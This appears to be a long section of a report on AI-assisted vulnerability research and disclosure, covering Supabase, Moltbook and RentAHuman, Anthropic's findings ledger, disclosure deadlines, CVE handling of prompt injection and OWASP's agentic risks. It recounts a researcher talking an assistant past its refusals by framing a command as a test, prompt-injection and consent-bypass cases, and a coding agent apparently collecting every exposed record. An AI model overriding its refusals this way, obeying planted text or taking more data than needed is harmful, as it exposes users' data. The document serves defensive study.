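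Pedhapati and colleagues say that the chain "could" give control of other databases. *Hacking Metabase Cloud*, a later Hacktron post by Jaiswal and Maini, puts it more strongly, as "how we got access to Supabase tenants". The post describes a similar failure at Metabase, a data analysis service, where the researchers ran code in their own customer space and then read the environment variables of 24 other customers.

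### Who did what in the three days

Hacktron's team found the chain in three days. Its AI tool gathered information about the target, read obscure documentation, analyzed large amounts of code, wrote test and attack scripts, and repeated tests. The team chose the target, came up with ideas, and used the tool to check them quickly.

The team estimates that the same search could have taken weeks without the tool. The estimate is plausible but untested, and it appears in a post that invites readers to join the tool's waiting list.

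An earlier attempt shows what can go wrong when a reviewer interprets a result too quickly. One of the researchers wanted to impress Lovable, whose app builder creates Supabase databases for its users, so he spent a night testing Lovable's assistant. The assistant had a read-only query tool and a more powerful tool for changing the database's structure. The database's change history listed a Lovable developer's email address as the author of every change, and the researcher took this as a sign that a highly privileged account was making them. He therefore tried to run unusual commands through the second tool. The assistant refused for about an hour, until he presented one as a test that the server ought to reject. By morning he believed he could read other users' databases.

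He then went through the finding with Lovable's security team and learned that the isolation between users had held. Lovable created a separate Supabase database for each user. The developer's address appeared because Supabase offered only personal access tokens at the time, so the token that created each database belonged to an individual.

That was a false positive by an experienced person, and it took someone who knew Lovable's system from the inside to correct it. An AI reviewer looking at the same email address could easily have reached the same conclusion. The model's refusals also gave little protection, since the researcher got past them in an hour. He still could not read the machine's files, because the database role lacked permission.

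### What Supabase's 0.000625% measures

Supabase told Hacktron that the chain worked only on databases that used an old version of its infrastructure, which it was already replacing. Its security chief, Bil Harmer, put their share at 0.000625%, or one in 160,000. At that rate, if each of the roughly 300,000 domains in UpGuard's scan had its own database, about two of those databases would have been affected.

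Hacktron's success is surprising because so few databases were affected. Someone who creates a few test databases would almost never get an affected one by chance. Perhaps Supabase was still placing new databases on the old version in some regions, or the figure counts only the databases that remained when Supabase calculated it. Hacktron says only that it "got lucky" because the migration was unfinished.

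The figure could count either the databases where an attack could begin or those it could eventually reach. The difference matters because the stolen credentials gave access to other databases in the region, so a few vulnerable starting points could have endangered many more customers. A customer would want to know how many databases an attack could reach, but Hacktron reports only the percentage. Supabase fixed the problem within a day of the report.

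### Three faults that Claude Mythos Preview found

Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call it a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Anthropic uses the model to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, which it reports privately before publishing. Anthropic's published findings on Supabase include the three below, which concern stored data, an AI feature and stored keys.

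Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SXD0NN2P* (2026) describes a fault in Supabase's dashboard, where developers view and edit their tables. A link to a table can include a filter, for example to show only recent orders. The dashboard inserted filters of a certain form into its database query without checking them, so an attacker could hide database commands in a link. When a signed-in developer opened the link, the dashboard ran the commands with its own high privileges. The attacker needed the project's identifier and the table's number, but no password or key. OpenClaw's control panel had a similar weakness, where opening a prepared link was enough to give away the owner's access.

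Since Supabase's fix, the dashboard builds its commands from pieces that the code marks as safe. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MEXHXGNE* (2026) reports the same type of fault on another dashboard page, where the browser also saved the planted text and would run it again on later visits.

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8* (2026) concerns the dashboard's AI assistant, which sends information to OpenAI's models. Each organisation chooses how much the assistant may share: nothing, the structure of its tables, or also its logs and stored rows. Each request named an organisation and a project separately. The server took the sharing permission from the organisation but never checked that the project belonged to it. A member of both a permissive organisation and a strict one could therefore apply the permissive organisation's setting to the strict organisation's project.

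That person could already see the strict organisation's data, so the fault did not expose it to a stranger. But the fault could send the data to a company that the organisation had chosen not to share it with, which matters most for health records. The server now checks that the project belongs to the organisation and uses both to set the sharing level.

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BTRNT5A3* (2026) covers the contact forms on Supabase's marketing pages, which send visitors' details to services such as Notion, a tool for storing documents and databases. The visitor's browser specified which Notion database to write to, and the server added its own Notion key without checking that choice. A stranger could have written to any database the key could reach, though the key never left the server. In Comet's theft, the caller probably also chose where a stored key would be used. Supabase's browser code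 now sends only the name of the page and form, and the server looks up the destination and rejects the submission if it finds none.

| Fault | Type | Claude's severity | Outside firm's severity | Supabase's severity | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands hidden in a dashboard link | SQL injection | High | Blank | Blank | May 3, 2026 |
| AI sharing choice bypassed | Authorisation bypass | Medium | Blank | Blank | August 9, 2026 |
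| Form visitor chooses where the server's keys apply | Broken access control | High | Blank | Blank | May 26, 2026 |

Counting such findings can overstate the number of separate faults. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-AM0R21ZY* (2026) reports that Supabase enforced its block on the AI assistant for projects with sensitive health data only in the browser, so a member could bypass it by contacting the server directly. The report on the sharing choice already mentions this gap, and one code change fixed both problems.

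### Ratings by a single assessor

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a finding has an outside firm's rating only if a firm has reviewed it, and a maintainer's rating only if the maintainer has supplied one. The blanks therefore mean that nobody outside Anthropic has published a judgement of how serious these three faults were. Anthropic's security team triaged them. According to the reports, Claude found the faults by reading code, and they were "not yet dynamically reproduced", meaning no one had confirmed them by carrying out the attack.

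The best outside evidence that the faults were real is that Supabase changed its code in each case. A patch doesn't confirm a fault's severity, though, because a developer may also close a gap that no attacker could have used. The patch for the dashboard link is dated one day before Anthropic sent its report. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports several such cases and suggests that the maintainers may have discovered the faults themselves. If Supabase did, the patch still shows that the fault was real, but Claude's report did not prompt it.

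Anthropic (2026) gives some idea of how far Claude's ratings can be trusted. Outside firms rated 1,868 of Claude's findings and gave 88.0% of them the same rating as Claude. They agreed with only 170 of its 302 critical ratings (56%), but with 1,079 of its 1,128 high ratings (96%), which is reassuring for the two high ratings in the table.

The comparison covers only findings that a firm reviewed, and the Supabase findings may differ from these. The firms may also have seen Claude's rating before choosing their own, which would increase agreement. Garrity objects that Anthropic doesn't publish a breakdown of the factors behind each rating, so readers cannot tell why an assessor chose "high".

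A single rating also doesn't reflect how a fault might combine with others. The badly configured program in SupaPwn was useless to anyone who could not already run commands on the machine, but it became serious because another fault supplied that access. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-XKHXVCFV* (2026) gives a low rating to a gap in Supabase's Postgres code, which downloaded programs and ran them as root without checking whether they had been altered. An attacker would first need write access to Supabase's file storage, but the gap would be very valuable to someone who had it.

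### RentAHuman and the single command

RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people for physical tasks, keeps its data in Firestore, a database on Google's Firebase platform. Gal Nagli, who wrote Wiz's account of Moltbook, described a leak at RentAHuman in a thread on X on March 13, 2026. Blockchain.News' *RentAHuman Data Breach Exposes 187,714 Emails* (2026) paraphrases his claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 187,714 personal email addresses within minutes of a single command.

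PointGuard AI's *RentAHuman Agentic Marketplace Leak Exposes 187K User Emails* describes how the assistant read the site's JavaScript files, extracted the database's address and wrote requests to it. The list of people for hire was open to anyone and included user numbers and customer identifiers from the payment company Stripe. RentAHuman's own interface limited what it returned, but the database behind it had no access rules. The assistant's steps were largely the same as those Wiz followed at Moltbook.

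The Blockchain.News summary says the discovery used "a few tokens", then blames the leak on "accessible tokens" and recommends better management of secrets. Nagli was probably referring to the units of text by which AI companies measure a model's use, to show that the search was cheap. PointGuard AI's account does not mention a stolen credential, and better management of secrets would not have closed an open database.

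Blockchain.News' *AI Agent Flags Exposed Databases* (2026) reports Nagli's claim that an AI agent also found the Moltbook fault. In February, Wiz had described that review as "browsing like normal users". Both statements can be true if Nagli had an agent do the browsing, but it is unclear how much of the work the agent did, so Moltbook is weak evidence about what AI reviewers can do on their own.

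Even at RentAHuman, a person picked the site and judged that the result was a leak. A one-line command also leaves the assistant to decide how much data to request. Reading a few records would have proved the fault, but the exact total suggests that the assistant counted or collected all of them.

### Laboratory tests and false positives

Published cases leave out most of the searches that failed. A controlled test avoids this problem by fixing the tasks in advance. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans*, published in January 2026, describes a test that Wiz ran with the AI security lab Irregular. They built ten web applications with faults modelled on real incidents, including exposed secrets and ways around a login, and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on them. SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges* reports that the agents solved nine.

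The agents did worse when Wiz and Irregular gave them less direction, which is closer to real work, so the nine out of ten result probably overstates what those models would have found on an unfamiliar site. It probably understates what today's models would find, since the tests took place in the second half of 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. The tests also don't measure how often an agent reports a fault that isn't there, because every application contained a real one.

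Anthropic's own programme has better data on false alarms. By November 2, 2026, its models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and judged 94.2% of those to be real, including faults that somebody else had already reported and faults that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic gives priority to the most serious candidates, so the rate may not hold for the rest. It warns that the 3,225 findings it sent to maintainers without an outside check may include false positives. The Supabase findings appear to belong to this group.

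Missed faults are harder to count. Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* describes three researchers who each worked with Claude on a fault in nginx, a widely used web server. Given the same prompt, Claude concluded in one conversation that an attack was impossible and in another produced one that worked. A reviewer who had asked only once might have dismissed a real vulnerability. Repeating the search helps, but people then have to compare the answers, and Calif's team still needed human judgement to work out how much damage the fault could do.

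Anthropic says that human review now limits how many vulnerabilities it can report. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, researchers have to reproduce each fault, rate it and check whether a fix already exists, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had reported.

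### The same speed for attackers

The assistant did nothing at RentAHuman that required Wiz's expertise or permission, so a thief could have given it the same command. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports such a case, in which the security company Gambit Security found that one person had used the two AI tools to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 and take hundreds of millions of records. The operators of ARTEX, the testing program that Amazon's decoys recorded, also automated their searches.

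Cisco Talos, a security research group, examined the prompt records that attackers' AI tools leave behind. Novices managed to create harmful software, but with limited success, while experienced users got far more out of the same models. This difference probably matters little for a fault as simple as an open database, but it would matter much more for a chain like SupaPwn, where people had to work out how the faults fitted together.

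Attackers also need less certainty than defenders. A thief can try ten suspected faults on a live site and ignore the nine that fail, but a researcher who reports nine false alarms wastes the maintainer's time and loses credibility. Faster searching therefore helps attackers more directly, at least until defenders can check and fix faults at a similar pace.

Defenders have more access than outside researchers. Supabase can fix a dashboard fault once for all customers of its hosted service. RentAHuman's developers could have given a coding assistant the same task before launch and gone further than Nagli by letting it attempt changes on a test copy and compare the results for several accounts.

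## How the findings were disclosed

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to someone who can fix it and publishing it after a fix or an agreed delay. Security researchers developed the practice for software that people install and update. It works less well for many of the findings described so far, which concern either a single running service or thousands of sites that their owners configured separately.

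### Eight findings compared

The table leaves out the thefts at Comet and METR, where the victims had to make the disclosure themselves.

| Finding and finder | Permission | Report and fix | What became public | Data the finder saw | Who told users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook's open database, Wiz | None | Direct message on X, fixed in about three hours | The site's name, the method and the counts | Keys, email addresses and private messages, since deleted | Moltbook, in effect, by resetting every agent's key |
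| Open Supabase tables, UpGuard | None | Notices to owners of the most exposed sites, no common fix | Totals and selected examples | Rows from thousands of databases | Left to each owner |
| OpenClaw's proxy fault, O'Reilly | None | Report to the project, which changed the code | The cause and some counts | Strangers' control panels | Nobody has a list of owners |
| Two commercial agents, IBM Research | Yes | Unclear | The faults, without product names | Data on an isolated copy | No live users affected |
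| An organisation's assistant, SRLabs | None | Unclear | The method, without the organisation's name | Sign-in tokens and one employee's profile | Unclear |
| Support-ticket attack, General Analysis | Not needed, own test system | Supabase added warnings and advice | The full demonstration | Invented tokens | No real users affected |
| SupaPwn, Hacktron | None | Reported on a Saturday night, fixed within a day | The full chain, about a month later | Credentials for Supabase's management system | Unclear |
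| A fault in Supabase's dashboard, Claude Mythos Preview | Not needed, public code | Private report, sent after a patch existed | The full report, over three months later | None | Unclear |

Moltbook and Supabase could act within hours because each runs its own service and can fix it for all users at once. Personal contact probably helped Hacktron. Pedhapati and colleagues had met Lovable's security team shortly before finding the chain, and they say both Lovable and Supabase kept in touch throughout.

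The last column has the most gaps. Researchers report to the operator, which controls the fix and usually has the users' contact details. Moltbook probably had no contact details for most of its accounts, so the closest it came to notifying users was a reset that locked everybody out.

### Deadlines and credit

In its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CVE Program, which runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, lists the elements most disclosure policies share but does not prescribe a policy. The finder makes a reasonable attempt to notify the supplier and sends a good report. The flaw stays secret for a period, called an embargo, while the supplier prepares a fix. The two sides then coordinate a publication date.

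Policies differ most on what happens when the supplier does nothing. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates between finders and suppliers. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains why Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for flaws, changed its rules in November 2026. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that its models find, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software.

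| Finder | From private report to publication | If the supplier has no fix by then |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Publishes, except in extenuating circumstances |
| Project Zero | 90 days, then 60 from February 2, 2027 and 30 from January 3, 2028 | Publishes |
| Anthropic | 90 days; for reports from January 1, 2027, 30 days for high and critical faults and 45 for others | Publishes, but may give 14 more days to a supplier that is making progress |
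| OpenAI | No fixed time | Usually waits for consent, but may publish if the supplier does not respond or act |

Project Zero used to allow 90 days for a fix and 30 more for users to install it. Silvanovich argues that the extra 30 days have lost their purpose, because attackers with language models can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Separate parties are also more likely to find the same flaw, and Anthropic says in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it already sees more of this rediscovery.

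Shorter deadlines put pressure on people who may have little time. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects maintainers to burn out and give up. Suppliers told Project Zero that a strict deadline could make them fix the bugs it reported before worse ones reported by others. That is one reason the team is shortening its deadline in stages.

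A deadline also has little effect if the finder doesn't enforce it. In June 2026, the security company VulnCheck pointed out that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day limit without being published. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports were overdue and gave the maintainers another 30 days. Large-scale AI searches may make missed deadlines common, since publishing findings responsibly also takes staff time.

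The two policies also treat severity differently, as Infosecurity Magazine notes in *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic sets shorter deadlines for serious faults, while Project Zero sets the same deadline for all, on the grounds that severity doesn't change how likely attackers are to find a fault. That is true, but severity does change how much harm they can do once they find it, so Anthropic's distinction seems reasonable. Its weakness is that Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about a rating, so a maintainer can gain 15 days by arguing a fault down from high to medium.

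Credit is less contentious. CERT/CC names the reporter unless the reporter objects. OpenAI credits its findings to "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark" and may also name a person or an AI system. Anthropic's reports on Supabase credit Claude with the discovery and Anthropic's security team with the triage.

### Anthropic's timeline and its sealed reports

Suppose Anthropic reports a high-severity fault on January 4, 2027. If the maintainer hasn't answered by January 19, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator, and it publishes on February 3. If the maintainer releases a patch on January 14, Anthropic may announce the fault then, but it generally holds back the full technical details until February 13 so that users can update. Project Zero would publish on its deadline in both cases.

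Anthropic also publishes a hash of a report before anyone can read the text. Any change to the text would produce a different hash, so readers can later check that the published report is the one Anthropic hashed. The hashed text includes the fault's description, location and severity ratings. Until Anthropic has told the maintainer, the public list shows only the hash and a date, which are no use to an attacker. The hash of a withdrawn finding stays on the list, so Anthropic can't quietly remove its mistakes.

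By Anthropic's dates, Claude found one of the faults in Supabase's dashboard on April 2, 2026, and Supabase released a patch on April 15. Anthropic sent its report on May 4, sealed it with a hash on May 17 and published it on August 17. The hash is good evidence that nobody rewrote the report between May and August. It can't show that Claude found the fault before Supabase did, because it came a month after the patch. The sealed text includes the April 2 date, but Anthropic wrote that text. Anthropic says that its commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. A hash lodged with an outside party on the day of discovery would be stronger evidence of the date.

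The policy covers open-source software, and closed-source software that Anthropic has permission to test. It governs Anthropic's own research, so it did not apply when Wiz's Gal Nagli used Claude Code to examine RentAHuman.

### Where hosted platforms fit badly

A deadline of 30 or 90 days gives a supplier time to write, test and distribute a patch. An operator can close an exposed database table in minutes, but a stranger can copy it just as quickly. The seven days that Anthropic allows for flaws under active attack would be far too long for a table of working keys, and even three hours was a long time at Moltbook.

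It is also hard to tell from outside whether an operator has finished a repair. Silvanovich says this has always been a problem with code that suppliers don't ship to users, and that her team often exchanges several messages about a single report. Project Zero will still track fixes, but publication no longer depends on them. At Moltbook, Wiz's reviewers kept finding open tables after the operator had begun its repairs, so a reviewer who stopped checking after the first fix would have announced that the problem was fixed while some tables were still open.

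Coordinated disclosure usually involves a finder and a supplier, but an exposed key also involves the company that issued it and the owner, who has to cancel it. Wiz deleted everything it had accessed at Moltbook. This protected the owners of the OpenAI keys in the private messages, but it left only Moltbook able to work out whom to warn. Before deleting the evidence, a finder could ask the operator to confirm that it has notified the keys' owners.

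Notifying every owner is impractical after a mass scan. If it took ten minutes to find and write to the owner of each of the 9,104 databases in which UpGuard found personal data, one person would need about 38 working weeks. Anthropic aims to give every affected maintainer information and support before it publishes a pattern that affects many projects, but an outside firm could hardly do this for thousands of small sites. Supabase can reach its customers directly, so the host is the better first contact for this kind of fault, even if it considers the configuration its customers' responsibility.

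Some small platforms have no obvious address for security reports, which may be why Nagli wrote to Moltbook's maintainer on X. According to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a finder who can't reach a supplier may publish alone or ask a coordinator to keep trying, and such suppliers often become easier to reach after someone publishes without them. Publishing is risky while a database is still open, because thieves can learn from the announcement where to look. The finder could instead ask the company that hosts the database to close it.

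### Which faults get a CVE

A CVE entry works best for a product with versions, such as OpenClaw, because users can see from it which release to install. The CVE Program's rules once limited entries to products that customers install or control, which the Cloud Security Alliance criticised as a poor fit for cloud services. Under the current rules, the type of technology, such as cloud services or AI, cannot be the sole reason to refuse an entry. SecurityWeek reports that Google Cloud now issues entries for critical flaws even when customers don't need to do anything, and tags those entries to show that the product is a hosted service.

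Configuration problems remain difficult to classify. Organisations that assign CVE entries should usually treat an insecure default as a vulnerability, but not a change that an authorised user made to a setting in a well-documented way. Moltbook's missing row-level rules don't fit clearly into either category, because on older Supabase projects a table created by code was open unless the developer secured it. That default was arguably insecure, but assigners may exempt a default that is consistently documented and widely known, and Supabase had documented this one. The dispute over CVE-2025-48757, which names Lovable, concerned a similar question.

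A CVE entry for Moltbook would have named one site and no fixed version for users to install. There is still a case for one, because the CVE rules favour publishing when people other than the supplier need to act, and agents' owners had to replace their keys. A small platform is unlikely to assign entries itself, so someone would have to request one, possibly from MITRE, which assigns them as a last resort. MITRE checks for reasonable evidence and publishes an entry only if the flaw is already public.

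The CVE Program is also piloting a scheme that allows companies that research frontier AI to issue CVE entries for the flaws they find. The companies must have a person validate each finding and identify the product by a repository or a download, which a live site may not have.

Even flaws in open-source software often get no CVE entry. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's list had 7,349 findings, which had received 230 CVE entries and 503 GitHub security advisories. At most one in ten therefore had an identifier, although some findings were recent and others were duplicates or had been withdrawn. Some maintainers had shipped a fix without an advisory. Finding no CVE for an agent platform is weak evidence that nobody has found a flaw in it.

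### When vendors accept prompt injection as a vulnerability

GitLab, which hosts software projects, accepted a prompt injection report as a vulnerability, CVE-2024-3303. The flaw let an attacker use planted text to extract the contents of a private issue. A researcher reported it through GitLab's bug bounty programme, and CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident centre, lists the versions that fixed it.

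Amazon accepted a newer case in Strands Agents Tools, its package of tools for building agents. According to GCVE, a vulnerability database, one of the tools runs Python code and normally asks a person for consent first. A crafted prompt could bypass that request by calling the tool through another tool that runs several in a batch, and passing a setting that turned the request off. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.5.

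In both cases an ordinary promise about the software failed, either that private issues stay private or that a person approves code before it runs. The supplier could restore that promise without making the model immune to planted text. The CVE Program's rules support this distinction between a broken promise and a model that follows planted text. Under those rules, getting past a detection or protection technique widely known to be imperfect should not normally count as a vulnerability, and a model's tendency to refuse planted instructions is arguably such a technique. A report that shows only that the model obeyed planted text is therefore weak, while one that shows the model reading data its user may not see, or skipping an approval, is much stronger. A draft guide to these decisions, discussed by the CVE Board, which oversees the program, concludes that most problems arise in applications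 of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

Of the vendors in these cases, Supabase came closest to treating the behaviour as expected. It acknowledged the support-ticket attack but treated it as a known risk of connecting a language model to data. No release of the connector fixes the fault, because the connector did what its settings allowed.

That position has some merit, since the developer chose the service role and the editor asked for approval. However, the connection was also unrestricted by default, and under the rules, a surprising default counts as a vulnerability. A supplier can weaken the case for a CVE by documenting the attack, because this makes the default formally less surprising even if few users read the documentation.

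Some programmes separate reports of model problems from reports of security flaws in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which covers Anthropic's own systems, appears to put adversarial testing of its models and the content of prompts and responses out of scope, and directs reports of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) to another address. This separation makes sense when a chatbot says something offensive. It is less helpful to someone reporting that a planted sentence led to the theft of a file, because the report seems to involve both a model problem and a security flaw.

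Public counts probably understate how many prompt injection flaws vendors accept. CIRCL listed 29 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, the standard class for prompt injection, after an update to the class in late October 2026. But CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* reproduces a note that indirect injection may belong in a different class if the root cause is trust in text from outsiders. The support-ticket attack would fit that description, so a search for CWE-1427 would miss cases like it.

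### The legal footing of unrequested tests

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation, and many other countries have similar laws. A researcher who sends an ordinary request to a database open to everyone can argue that no barrier existed. SRLabs signed in with an administrator's password, so it would have a much harder time making that argument. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but this doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing.

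A safe harbour is an organisation's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for companies, records a general safe harbour and an AI safe harbour separately for each programme. Its record for Anthropic's former disclosure programme lists the general one as granted and leaves the AI one blank. That programme now sends researchers to Anthropic's bug bounty, so the blank doesn't show whether the company currently offers an AI safe harbour. The separate record is useful because a promise that covers only unauthorised access might not protect a tester who breaks a company's terms of use without breaking into anything, for example by persuading a model to produce forbidden text.

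Researchers who report flaws usually accept conditions on when they can publish. Anthropic asks people who report flaws in its systems not to tell anyone else until it gives written permission. When Anthropic finds a flaw in someone else's system, its policy lets it publish after a fixed number of days. Both arrangements are common, but they give outside researchers less control over timing than Anthropic has.

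Agent platforms expose another gap in safe harbours, which bind only the organisations that offer them. SRLabs used a token from one organisation's assistant to send a request to Microsoft. Even if that organisation had invited the test, its permission might not have covered Microsoft's service. A reviewer who tries an OpenAI key found in a Moltbook message faces the same problem with OpenAI and the key's owner. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the key without using it.

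U.S. copyright law also creates uncertainty. It restricts bypassing technical locks but allows temporary exemptions, including one for security research. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, listed September 28, 2026 as the deadline for comments on petitions to renew exemptions. Taking apart a protected program might involve bypassing a lock, but reading an unlocked table normally would not.

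In Paul, Weiss' *Moltbook, Part 2*, John Carlin, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, praises Wiz's work and calls the outcome a sign that responsible disclosure worked. He says Moltbook responded quickly after Wiz published, but the repair came before publication. O'Reilly's earlier warning had also gone a day without a useful response, so the case is weak evidence that a single private report is enough.

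### Limits the researchers set themselves

Researchers working without a contract set very different limits. Bitsight did not interact with any gateway outside its control, while UpGuard and Crissy Field read data but changed nothing. At Moltbook, Wiz first requested three agents' keys and five owners' details, and eventually edited a post.

A small sample usually proves an exposure as well as a large one. Three keys from strangers' accounts were enough to show that Moltbook's table was open, and collecting the other 1.5 million would not have strengthened the proof. A researcher who needs the total for a report can often get it with a count query, without retrieving any records. Outsiders can't confirm that a researcher has deleted data afterwards, so the most reliable protection is not to collect it.

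IBM, SRLabs and Symbiotic Security withheld the names of the operators. This protects an operator that has not finished its repairs, but it also keeps customers from asking their supplier about the fault. A finder could publish the name once the fault is fixed, although a client that hired the finder may not agree.

Wiz's post named Moltbook and printed its database address and publishable key, but masked the agents' keys. If the reviewers and the operator had both overlooked an unprotected table, any reader of the post could have opened it. The added risk was small because the key was already in the site's own pages, but printing it did not help readers understand the fault.

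### What the AI Vulnerability Database records about Moltbook

Public catalogues of AI failures can record cases that don't fit a CVE. The AI Vulnerability Database has an entry on Moltbook dated March 4, about a month after the repair (AVID, 2026). It lists the site as the affected system and the missing row-level rules as the cause, with credit to Wiz. Someone looking for past faults in agent platforms could find the entry without knowing the name Moltbook.

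The entry's details are less reliable. It repeats Wiz's unexplained total of 35,000 email addresses, while the OECD's incident database gives a different figure. Two catalogues can disagree about an event even when a well-documented account of it exists, and neither of these figures comes from an independent count.

AVID's entry also omits O'Reilly's separate discovery and the later reset of agents' keys. According to the entry, Moltbook resolved the issue within hours, which is true of the tables but could mislead an owner whose OpenAI key was in a private message. The impact field reads "none", probably because nobody filled it in, even though the description lists exposed keys and messages. Anyone who used the field to count serious incidents would leave Moltbook out.

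## Whether existing security practice covers agent-specific risks

Under the CVE Program's rules, software that doesn't behave as promised normally counts as vulnerable, but a model that follows planted text may not. Reviewers face a similar distinction when they decide what to test on an agent platform. Some people think the faults are old ones, such as missing access rules, exposed panels and keys with too much access, and that known practice is enough if operators apply it. Others think the assumptions behind that practice don't hold for agents, because an agent's actions depend partly on text that strangers wrote.

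### The case for each position

IBM's penetration tests support parts of both views. Eykholt and colleagues write that many agent vulnerabilities are "not fundamentally novel" and belong to classes long known in computing. For example, users of the platform for building agents could write their own tools, and a debugging page ran those tools directly on the company's servers without involving the model. The platform's team had set few restrictions because it expected users to add safeguards before putting an agent into service. A tester who knew nothing about language models could have found this flaw.

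The same paper calls the risks of agents "fundamentally different" because an ordinary application offers fixed functions, while an agent writes and runs new code in response to outside text. Kim and colleagues write that agents differ from traditional software in three ways, since they combine program logic with a model's reasoning, choose their own steps according to the task and context, and retrieve memories by similarity of meaning instead of through fixed queries. All three make a test result less likely to stay valid. A tester may confirm that a tool behaves safely in one sequence of steps, but the agent may use it in another sequence the next day.

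Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) make the strongest claim, writing in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that once AI began taking actions, "the nature of security changed forever." They lead work on agents at OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance. Qi and colleagues are more moderate. They say that the risks they survey are not exclusive to agents but are much more severe there, since planted text that makes a chatbot write something misleading can make an agent run code. Their view fits most of the published cases, though it leaves open whether an ordinary review would reveal the difference in severity.

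### OWASP's two lists

OWASP's best-known list covers the ten most critical risks in web applications. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), which tests an AI-driven worm on a network of deliberately faulty machines, uses the 2025 edition as its baseline. That edition ranks broken access control first, security misconfiguration second, and supply chain failures, a new category, third. It also moved server-side request forgery, in which a user gets a server to send a request to an address the user chooses, into broken access control. Moltbook's open tables and the debug page that SRLabs found therefore fall under the first two headings, and the flaw that exposed Comet's saved keys probably does too.

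OWASP (2025) published a separate list for agents, "OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026", on December 9, 2025. Sotiropoulos (2026) explains each entry with an example in *Agentic Security*, a set of slides on the website of the US standards institute NIST. The right-hand column below gives a test for each risk that a reviewer could run on a copy of a platform. These tests are illustrations and do not come from OWASP.

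| Risk | What goes wrong | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden text replaces the user's goal | Plant a harmless instruction wherever strangers can write |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses permitted tools in a harmful way | Ask it to "clean up old records" and see what it deletes |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A credential passes to an agent that should not have it | Check whether a weaker agent can use a stronger one's token |
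| Supply chain | An outside tool or connector changes the agent's behaviour | Alter a tool's description and see whether the platform notices |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs unsafe code during a task | Try to reach the host and the internet from the agent's container |
| Memory and context poisoning | False stored text steers later tasks | Save a false fact in one session and look for it in the next |
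| Insecure communication between agents | Agents accept forged messages | Register a copy of a trusted agent |
| Cascading failures | One wrong output spreads to other agents | Send one agent a false alert and watch the others |
| Exploited human trust | A person approves a harmful action because the agent sounds sure | See whether the approval screen shows the action or only a summary |
| Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose and may hide it | Compare its own report with an independent log |

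An ordinary penetration test would include the fifth test and much of the third, but probably few of the others. Sotiropoulos advises regular red teaming, in which testers imitate attackers, to check for planted instructions, unsafe code, altered components, cascades and rogue behaviour. He also warns against treating a passed test as permanent.

### NIST, MITRE and what is binding

NIST's general testing guide (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2008) recommends how to plan and run technical security tests and explains the benefits and limits of each technique. It is intended as an overview, not a complete testing programme, and it predates language-model agents by well over a decade. It still helps reviewers organise a test, but they need other sources to decide which agent attacks to try.

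NIST began work on standards for agents in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The most detailed result so far is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), which sets out ten principles, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and a person should step in when the stakes are higher. The rules on what an agent may do should be separate from the model's decisions about what to attempt, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, and a practical guide is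 still to come.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), also from October, contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. (US agencies now call AI "super intelligence" under a September executive order.) The document's definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, so the support-ticket attack would not count. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects to this exclusion and notes that the monitoring advice also omits identities and API tokens. Parnes co-founded a security company, but the objection matters to any business that runs agents on customers' text.

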